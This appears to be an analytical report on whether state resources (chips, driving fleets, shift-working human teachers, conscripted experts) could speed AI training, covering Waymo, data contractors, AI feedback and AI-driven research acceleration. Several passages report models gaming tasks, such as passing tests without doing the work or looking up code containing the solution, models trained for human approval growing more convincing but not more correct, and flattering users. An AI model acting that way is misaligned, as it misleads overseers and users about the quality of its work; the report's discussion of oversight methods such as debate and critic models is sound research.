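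As tasks get longer, each round of training takes longer. If a model had to work for a full day before anyone could judge the result, 650 rounds would take 21 months and 10,000 would take 27 years. Developers can shorten the wait by training on attempts that finish early while slower ones continue, or by rewarding partial progress. A state with more machines could run more attempts in each round, which would make each update more reliable and might reduce the number of rounds. But more machines would not make a laboratory experiment finish sooner or a customer reply faster.

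Sanders made much the same point in reply to Christiano. He agreed with nearly everything Christiano said about parallel copies, but he expected contact with the real world to be the bottleneck, so that 10,000 copies might not help. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours because a computer can represent the board perfectly and determine the winner with very little computation. Neither is true of driving. Simulated roads are imperfect, so companies have to send fleets of cars onto real ones. Collisions do too much harm for the companies to learn from them freely, so they also pay test drivers and people who label recordings.

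Sanders also conceded that his 40% depended on the deadline. If AGI existed in 2023, there would be plenty of time to train it for most jobs by 2043, but if it arrived in 2038, there would be only four years. So his estimate doesn't imply a 60% chance that AI will always take as long to learn as people do. He had trouble imagining how an AI could become the world's best swimming instructor through massive trial and error on children, but he thought it might first become excellent at AI research and then apply that understanding to teaching swimming.

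### Self-driving cars as a test

Self-driving cars were the main example on the skeptical side. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had been working for 14 years without reaching human-level performance. They collected more than 30 forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive, most of which had already proved too optimistic. Christiano had lost a bet on the subject. In 2017 he expected the public to be able to hail a driverless taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, but the actual number was one at most. He still gave about an 80% chance of human-level driving within ten years.

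The record looks very different in 2026. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million earlier miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, but a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

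Waymo's cars now have a better injury record than human drivers on the streets they serve. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not think it obvious that AI drivers would match people in cost and quality even by 2043. Christiano's forecast is doing well, but he meant driving as safely as a tourist would in a random American city, and Waymo operates in only 13 areas.

But it took about 17 years, even with simulation. Waymo (2020) reported more than 15 billion simulated miles and more than 20 million on public roads, a ratio of about 750 to one. If the software had learned as much from a simulated mile as from a real one, the company would have had little need for road tests. Simulated miles probably teach less because, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue, a simulation is only as good as its model of reality, and a good model of reality is much of what the software has to learn.

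Simulation has nevertheless become central to the work. Test cars cannot meet every rare event on the road, so Waymo (2026) uses a simulator in which other traffic reacts to the car's choices, and tests some of the rarest events there before its cars encounter them. *Waymo Safety Methodology* describes an inner loop, in which the software practices by reinforcement learning in simulation, and an outer loop, which uses driving on real streets. In the outer loop, an automated critic flags poor driving, and engineers turn it into training examples, test the new version in simulation, and release it only if it passes a safety review. More chips speed up the inner loop and the simulated tests, but they do not add real miles to the outer loop.

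Using more cars speeds up the collection of driving experience, which supports Christiano's view. Waymo now drives over four million miles a week, which the company equates to more than four human lifetimes of driving. Its total has more than doubled since September 2025, when it stood at 127 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

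Fleet size also determines how quickly anyone can tell whether the software is safe. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Even if a new version had no such crashes, it would have to drive about 14 million miles before we could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. Waymo's current fleet drives that far in three and a half weeks, but a fleet a tenth of the size would take eight months.

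Waymo still takes some steps one after another when it brings its cars somewhere new. In July 2026 it was testing a new vehicle model with a specialist on board and preparing to remove the specialists in four new cities, where employees would be the first passengers. In Houston, it opened the service to everyone six months after the first public rides.

Freeways have been harder. California barred Waymo's cars from them on November 11, after the cars repeatedly drove into active work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt in California that year. More than 270 million miles of driving, mostly elsewhere, had not prepared the cars for closed freeway lanes.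 The engineers had to see the failure before they could correct it, and they won't know whether the correction is enough until the cars return to freeways.

However, not all of the 17 years count as serial time. Christiano objected that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had counted the slow progress of self-driving cars more than once, as evidence of missing methods, inadequate hardware and slow feedback, when any one of these could explain it. He thought missing methods were the most likely cause. We can't tell from Waymo's history whether he was right, because its software, computers and fleet all improved at the same time.

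Waymo's safety record does count against the highest estimates of the brain's computing power. Christiano estimated that driving uses perhaps a tenth of the brain, and that self-driving cars in 2023 ran on about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the whole brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, a tenth of it is at least 100,000 times as fast as the car's computer. Even if Waymo's present computers are ten times as powerful as he thought, its cars avoid injuries better than people do with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power those estimates imply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed that AI might need 10,000 times less computing than a brain. Still, the bottom rows of the table, where a national cluster saves months or years of computing time, look less likely than the top row, where it saves 45 minutes.

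A government that wanted self-driving cars sooner could have bought more cars, hired more test drivers and closed some roads for practice. A fleet ten times the size of Waymo's present one would cover the 14 million miles in two and a half days. But the engineers would still have had to work out why a car entered a closed lane, change the software, send the car back out, and repeat this for the next failure.

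## What human teachers working in shifts could add

The claimed speedup depends on teams of people teaching the machine day and night, as well as on hardware. This assumes that an AI learns from teachers somewhat as a child does, an idea nearly as old as the electronic computer.

### The child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty people working steadily at his own rate, about a thousand digits of program a day, might write an adult mind by hand in fifty years if they threw nothing away. As a faster method, he suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He assumed, as a first approximation, that this would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also expected the first child program to be poor, so the experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned,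 change it and start again. Shifts of teachers could shorten each round of schooling, but the rounds would still have to happen one after another.

Turing noticed that rewards and punishments are a slow way to teach. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who could learn the poem "Casabianca" only by guessing, and who would be hit many times because each wrong guess earned a blow. So Turing wanted teachers to give instructions in some language as well.

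In *Raising AI* (2014), Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett described nine ways to tutor a general learning system. A tutor can add rewards for good moves, split a task into parts, begin with easier versions, choose the situations the pupil meets, or steer its actions directly. The tutor can also demonstrate the task, give instructions at each step, explain beforehand, or do the task together with the pupil. Bieger and his colleagues tried most of these methods on a simple program that had to cross a grid or solve a small sliding puzzle, and showed cases where tutoring greatly reduced the number of practice steps. They chose those cases to show that tutoring can help, so the results don't establish that it usually does.

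Learning with a human tutor can take longer even if it requires fewer steps, because a virtual pupil may take thousands of steps a second and no human can keep up. If the pupil takes 1,000 steps a second alone but only one a second with a human tutor, the tutor has to reduce the number of steps by a factor of more than 1,000 to save any time. Bieger and colleagues suggested using specialized AI systems as tutors instead, and thought that AGIs might eventually raise other AGIs.

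### The arithmetic of shifts

A full-time teacher works about 40 hours of the 168 in a week, so teachers working in shifts could give one learner at most 4.2 times as much teaching as one teacher could. Suppose a machine needed the 200 million seconds of experience that a person needs to grow up, and got all of it from teachers. Its education would take about 26 and a half years at 40 hours a week, or six years and four months with teachers working around the clock.

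That would save an enormous amount of time, but only if the machine learned at human speed and could learn only while a teacher was present. *How Artificial General Intelligence Might Train Itself* (Noever, McKee and Regian, 2025) reports that OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 practiced the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day. That is about 66,000 times as fast as real time. Language models can also practice overnight on tasks that people wrote during the day.

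Teaching many copies at once offers larger gains, but it removes most of the reason for night work. A state would need 4,200 people to fill a thousand teaching posts around the clock, and the same people could teach 4,200 copies during ordinary working hours. If the copies can pool what they learn, both arrangements provide equal amounts of teaching. Working in shifts would require fewer machines but would not get the teaching done sooner.

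### Pooling what copies learn

Ordinary training already combines what many copies of a model have learned after every batch, though extra copies help less and less beyond the critical batch size. Copies can also train separately for a while. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at DeepMind trained eight copies of a language model, combining their changes only once every 500 steps, and the result was as good as combining them at every step. But all eight copies were learning the same skill, predicting web text.

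Merging copies that have learned different subjects is less reliable. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues trained eight copies of an image-recognition model, each on a different task, then merged them by adding up the changes in their parameters. On average, a merger of two copies kept about 99% of the separate copies' accuracy, but the best merger of all eight kept only about 91%.

Each copy could also write out worked examples of what it has learned, and the developer could train a single model on all of them, without merging parameters. DeepSeek described doing this for its V3.2 model in late 2025, with specialist copies for mathematics, programming and other fields. The combined model was only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning removed the difference. This partly answers Byrnes's question about whether ten copies could combine ten different lessons,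 at least for skills that a model can put into text. The method requires an extra stage of training.

### How people teach models now

Human teachers mostly produce material for a model to learn from later, and rarely teach it live as they would a child. The simplest kind is a demonstration, in which a person writes a good answer and the model learns to imitate it. In preference rating, a person picks the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict those choices, then grades the first model's answers during reinforcement learning.

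Preferences are a crude signal, according to *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature from The Verge. A model may learn to tell users they have made an excellent point when its developers wanted it to check facts. Labs therefore pay lawyers, doctors and consultants to write rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers. An OpenAI rubric for a question about an unresponsive neighbor gives credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and it has 16 other criteria. People often spend ten hours or more on one rubric, and labs order tens or hundreds of thousands of them for one training run.

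People create a practice task by writing an instruction and an automatic test of whether the model has carried it out. The task is often set inside a copy of a website or an office program. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers, put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

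One task can provide a lot of practice. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt, and that the developer reuses the task in five runs. That comes to 320 attempts and 160 million tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the computing costs $2,400, which is more than most tasks cost to write.

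Rubrics multiply a teacher's work in a similar way. A person who compared two answers every five minutes would make 120 judgments in ten hours. If they instead spent those hours writing a rubric with a dozen criteria, and a grading model applied it to 320 attempts, that would give 3,840 judgments. Each judgment still carries very little information by Turing's measure, but the grading model can make it without a person present.

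### Thirty thousand contractors

AI companies spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, according to rough industry estimates in *Feeding the machine*. Mercor, one large supplier, is a startup that recruits professionals and sells their work to the labs. Its chief executive claims a network of more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). About 30,000 of them work in a typical week, according to beSpacific. The company pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Recruiters offer up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer and $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

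The business of supplying people to train AI is growing fast. Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, and 91% of it came from companies that build large AI models (The Information, *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). In July it was billing at a rate of $2 billion a year, twice the rate of four months earlier, and contractors reportedly received 60–70% of the total (Outlook Business, *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*). Its rival Handshake was approaching $1 billion a year (Hornstein and Weinberg, *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*). A state recruiting teachers over those four months would have had to hire as many as Mercor started with just to match the number Mercor added.

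These figures allow a rough estimate of how much time longer working hours could save. If Mercor's contractors earn $100 an hour on average, $4 million a day pays for about 280,000 hours of work a week. At that rate, 100,000 rubrics that take ten hours each would need about three and a half weeks. If a state got all 30,000 contractors to work 40 hours a week, they would finish in less than one week. For 500,000 rubrics, the time would fall from 18 weeks to about four, a saving of roughly three months. The real saving would probably be smaller, since labs use several suppliers and can order material while an earlier model is still training.

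Barber and Denain's interviewees said that keeping up quality was the main limit on growth, and that experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage. Models find ways to pass a test without doing the task. In a programming exercise, for example, a model may look up a later version of the code that already contains the solution. People have to find such loopholes, fix them and test the task again, often many times.

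Some of the teachers cheat too. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, and that its suppliers have dismissed several of them for letting AI do the work. Reviewers are told not to use AI detectors, which are unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A larger workforce needs more reviewers, who may also do poor work.

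### More teachers or better ones

A small group of teachers can greatly improve a model. In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters but had not been trained on the contractors' work.

After that, the returns fall quickly. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Each doubling of the number of human ratings raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 40 hours of rating a week to 168 is slightly more than two doublings, so it would add about 2.3 points.

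The quality of teaching can matter more than the amount. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta trained a large model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. In tests on a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality improved the answers, but using up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not.

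More detailed feedback also helps. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, another data supplier, found that training with rubrics instead of a single overall grade for each answer raised the score on a medical test by roughly 30%. A language model wrote the rubrics, guided by reference answers.

Most of these experiments measured how well a model answers questions, and the labs have published much less about how much expert-written practice tasks help. Mechanize argues that tasks and compute complement each other, so a developer who spends heavily on one and little on the other wastes most of the money. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible. A state with ten times the machines would need more good tasks to use them well. It could easily afford them, since a million tasks at $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, less than 1% of the yearly budget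 that Berg and Ho imagined. It would have more trouble getting a million tasks that a model could not cheat on.

### Secrets, exercises and conscripts

A state's clearest advantage is access to specialists whom companies cannot hire to teach AI, such as nuclear weapons designers, signals intelligence analysts and submarine commanders. Foody says models don't know how people do a task, or how a particular organization does it, until somebody supplies that knowledge. Armed forces have plenty of both kinds, much of it classified. In those fields a government program could save years, because companies might never get the material. But knowing how a navy hunts submarines would do little to make an AI better at biology or programming.

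Military exercises could help train an AI because they test decisions against a thinking opponent, but few are held. The US Army's National Training Center in California hosts about ten brigades a year for large mock battles. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went through about 650 rounds of acting and learning, which would take about 65 years at one exercise per round. The records would still be useful, particularly for making a simulator more realistic, because each exercise contains thousands of smaller decisions.

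Simulators would then provide most of the practice. Noever and colleagues at an Alabama technology company built a simple one for planning routes and presented their paper on it at a military training conference. One AI agent proposes a route between two cities, and another tries to improve it. The program scores both on distance, travel time, fuel and danger. A military could supply real data about roads, vehicles and threats, and its officers could say how much danger they would accept to save an hour. The officers would do this mainly while designing the simulator, so they would not need to sit with the agents overnight.

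A state could also conscript experts or borrow them from their employers. This might help if a field had very few qualified people and the labs were competing for them. However, the government could not easily tell whether a conscripted radiologist was rating answers carefully. Contractors already cut corners in jobs they chose and can leave, and people with less choice might do worse. Borrowing engineers from AI companies would also slow those companies' own work.

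### AI teachers

AI can already give some of the feedback that companies used to buy from people. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained some models to summarize text using human preferences, and others using preferences from another language model. Human judges preferred the summaries from models trained on human feedback to the original model's 73% of the time, and those from models trained on AI feedback 71% of the time. When the judges compared the two kinds directly, they liked them equally well. The researchers estimated that AI ratings cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. AI feedback helped even when the model giving it was no larger than the one being trained.

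That last result is relevant to the claim because it means a model can improve without a teacher more capable than itself. This may have been possible because judging a summary is easier than writing one. The experiment covered only summaries and chat, so it does not show that models could replace experts in law or medicine.

In some games, human lessons have been a handicap. Noever and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned entirely by playing against itself. Within days it surpassed the earlier version that had beaten a world champion. DeepMind also trained a similar network on expert human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

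Other games have needed people at the start. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8% of human players of StarCraft II, began by imitating recorded human games, because random play in such a complicated game rarely leads to anything useful. Noever and colleagues did something similar in a game where one agent puts faults into software and another repairs them. They gave the first agent a small set of common faults, which it varied and combined, and automatic tests checked the repairs. They conclude that AI can largely train itself, but people still have to select the human knowledge and design the simulations carefully.

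### A pupil as good as its teachers

Once a model matches its teachers, they can no longer show it better answers than its own. Their practice tasks also become less useful. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes, since no attempt is better than another. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeded about 70% of the time. A model at its teachers' level would soon have little left to learn from most of the tasks that they could do themselves.

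So far, demand for teachers has risen as models have improved. The computer scientist Daniel Kang points out in *Feeding the machine* that demand should fall if AI is becoming general, since a general system should not need new data for every kind of work. One explanation is that models have matched people at some tasks but not others, and the labs keep moving their teachers to the next field. That would be a reason to hire teachers for years to come, but it would not support the idea that a machine will reach human level at everything and then learn more from human teachers.

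Teachers may still be useful after that, because checking is often easier than doing. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had one model answer each problem in a set of school mathematics problems 100 times, and trained another to pick the best answer. This improved the results about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. A computer can also check a formal proof that no human teacher could have written, and an engineer can time a program without being able to write a faster one. Teachers can therefore set tasks they cannot do themselves, if they can reliably test the result.

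Checking is much less reliable when people have to judge an answer by reading it. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval on reading questions and programming problems. The models became more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points in reading and 18 points in programming. The judges had only a few minutes for each answer, so longer inspections might have caught more of the errors, and shifts could provide the extra hours. But the evidence that would show whether a war plan or an economic policy is sound may not exist for years.

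In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 closed nearly 80% of the gap between its teacher's performance and the best it could do, using a method that favored its own confident answers over the teacher's. Simple training on the weaker model's labels usually closed only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. A weak teacher can bring out abilities that a model already has, but how well this works depends on the task.

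AI can also help its human teachers check its work. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two language models that had read the stories argued for opposite answers. The people chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. That year Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find mistakes in other models' answers. It sometimes reported problems that did not exist, but it also found hundreds of errors in training material that human teachers had rated flawless.

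## When AI systems do the research

Building a better model involves teaching it, but also deciding what to try, writing the code, running the tests and interpreting the results. Once an AI matches good researchers at all of this, a developer can run more copies of it instead of hiring people, even if it still can't do simple physical tasks. That would change which resources are worth having, and therefore what a state could contribute.

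Extra people would lose most of their value once AI systems do the research. On the older assumption that a human-level AI takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run, one H100 at 40% utilization could run four copies, and a tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could run about 700,000. If a government lent the company a thousand good engineers, it would add one person for every 700 copies. Even if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, the company would have 7,000 copies working day and night.

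Compute would become more valuable because it would run both the copies of the AI systems and their experiments. How much extra labor alone speeds up research depends on how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### Compute and labor

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into a process to what comes out. A standard one is

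*Y* = (*aKʳ* + (1 − *a*)*Lʳ*)^(1/*r*)

*K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labor from people or AI, and *Y* is the speed of progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight *a* sets the importance of compute relative to labor, and *r* sets how easily one can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1 / (1 − *r*). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute.

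If *a* is 0.5 and *r* is −1, then σ is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2*KL* / (*K* + *L*). A thousand times the labor alone gives 2,000 / 1,001, or about twice the progress, because the researchers run out of experiments to learn from. Ten times the compute alone gives 20 / 11, or about 1.8 times, because the researchers can't keep up with the results. Both together give about 20 times. The table compares this with cases where the two inputs substitute more easily.

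| Change | Progress if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the labor | 2.0× | 32× | 266× |
| 10 times the compute | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| Both | 20× | 100× | 302× |

When inputs are complements, extra labor can speed up progress only to a limit, much as extra machines can under Amdahl's law. The limit depends heavily on *r*. When *r* is −1, unlimited labor can only double the speed of progress, but when *r* is −0.2 and σ is about 0.83, it can raise the speed 32-fold. There is no limit if σ is 1 or more.

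If AI does all the research, the same chips supply both *K* and *L*, which a lab with human staff buys separately. A lab with ten times the chips can then run ten times as many experiments and ten times as many copies of the AI researcher, so in this formula it makes progress ten times as fast, whatever σ is. Pooling the five labs' chips would give OpenAI 3.5 times the compute. With human staff and σ at 0.5, that would yield only 1.6 times the progress, while with an AI staff it would yield 3.5 times, or somewhat less, since many researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work.

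That jump in value comes only when AI can do the whole job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that complement one another, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest until AI learns them. By design, the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes those shortages and a lack of data, any of which can reduce how much a better AI speeds up research.

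### Estimates from four labs

The argument over σ matters most for what researchers call a software-only intelligence explosion. AI improves its own methods on a fixed stock of chips, the better methods let those chips run more copies, and progress gets faster and faster. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, described the process with

d*A*/d*t* = θ*Aᵠ* *F*(*K*, *L*)*ᵏ*

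*A* is the quality of the lab's methods, *F* is the production function above and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether each improvement makes the next one of the same proportional size easier (above 1) or harder (below 1) to find. The exponent *k*, which is at most 1, accounts for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel.

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + *k* to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is exactly 1, labor counts only in proportion to its weight, so φ + (1 − *a*)*k* must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, φ must exceed 1. In that case progress would have exploded even with a fixed human staff, which they find fairly implausible.

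The estimate of σ comes from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the labs responded by using much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, that response gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that compute and labor are easy to substitute for each other.

But labs may have bought more compute because their models had grown. An experiment close to the scale of a lab's best model costs more each year, even as each FLOP gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which the input is the number of such experiments a lab can afford. It gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

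The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This keeps the number of large experiments constant, which pushes the second estimate strongly towards zero. They acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong. The ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI, which, according to Epoch AI, used most of its research computing that year for experiments.

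The first estimate is uncertain too. It falls to 1.49 if the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. A value of 0.89 would mean the two inputs are complements rather than substitutes. Their headcounts also include sales and office staff, and many of their wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

### Davidson's takeoff model

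The best-known forecast to include such feedback is Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. In his model, spending on chips, chip quality, software quality and the share of research that AI could do all affected one another.

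Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take about 10³⁶ FLOP of training with 2020 methods, and 20% automation a ten-thousandth of that. He thought there was a 50% chance of going from 20% to full automation within three years, and a 25% chance within one. Pooling the five labs' chips would cover about a seventh of such a gap in training compute on a logarithmic scale, which would save about five months of a three-year takeoff if progress on that scale were steady.

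In the 2023 model, investment rises sharply once AI has shown its economic value, much like Bostrom's surge of effort near human level. Companies have already made much of that investment. Davidson has also shifted his attention from the whole economy to the labs. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden modeled what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of ordinary progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth. The 2023 model is still a useful account of how the feedback works, but its dates and training requirements are outdated.

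### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI already does much of the labs' research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday put in by the company's research staff. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

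These figures measure activity, and OpenAI expects progress to rise more slowly than activity does. The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. On tasks of four to eight hours, people had to step in during more than half of the successful attempts.

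A controlled trial would be better evidence, but trials have become hard to run. In early 2025 METR randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools. Too many developers refused to do any work without AI, so METR (2026) considers the estimated speedup unreliable and probably too low.

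That leaves surveys and indirect estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), people typically reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI had quadrupled their own output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this to mean that AI helps the company as much as if everyone thought, talked and typed four times as fast, which it considers very unlikely.

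Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If coding and other work have an elasticity of substitution of 1, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Other elasticities hardly change the answer. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled, so an eightfold rise rules that case out.

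Eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI. Correcting for this, and for AI helping most with unimportant code, brings Kwa's estimate down to around two. His overall guess was about 2.5. He then used a rule in which research speed depends on labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45, so a 2.8-fold rise in labor speeds up research by only about 1.8 times.

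Faster thinking can also move the delay to another stage of research. If AI produced hypotheses in biology or medicine faster than laboratories could test them, testing would become the bottleneck. AI labs can test many ideas on computers, without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, but they still need enough computing power to run the tests. OpenAI thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

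### A doubling at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

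The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the most important part. Still, the result surprised people who knew the field well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher on the subject, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

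Another possible explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Epoch AI found that these models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones, and noted that heavier use of reinforcement learning began at about the same time. But METR's comparison period ran until October 2025, about a year after the first reasoning models appeared, so their arrival can explain only part of a later doubling unless its effects were delayed.

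Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods in turn depend equally on labor and compute, with an elasticity of 1, labor has to rise ninefold (three squared). Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at 12.

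This is far above Kwa's estimate from July, partly because models improved in between and partly because Cotra counts the growth of training runs separately. Her tenfold figure assumes an elasticity of 1, so it can't be evidence that the elasticity is 1. The tripling of progress in methods, if real, would be more informative. In the worked case with σ at 0.5, extra labor could at most double the pace, so a tripling would require compute and labor to substitute for each other more easily than in that case.

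### Patel and Erdil

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how far this acceleration will go. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He thinks the progress that follows will produce AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

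Patel argues mainly by comparison with mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics such as Toby Ord reply that AI still shows little ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians often value a proof mainly for the theory it leads to, while AI labs only need a method that works, which they can check by measuring. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighboring fields might be enough to find one. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

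Others had objected that AI is far less useful in ordinary jobs. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, largely agrees, and says that models' weak ability to learn limits their productivity. But his argument requires only that AI be good at AI research, which could produce systems without that weakness. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 fits this view, though the company may only have been catching up.

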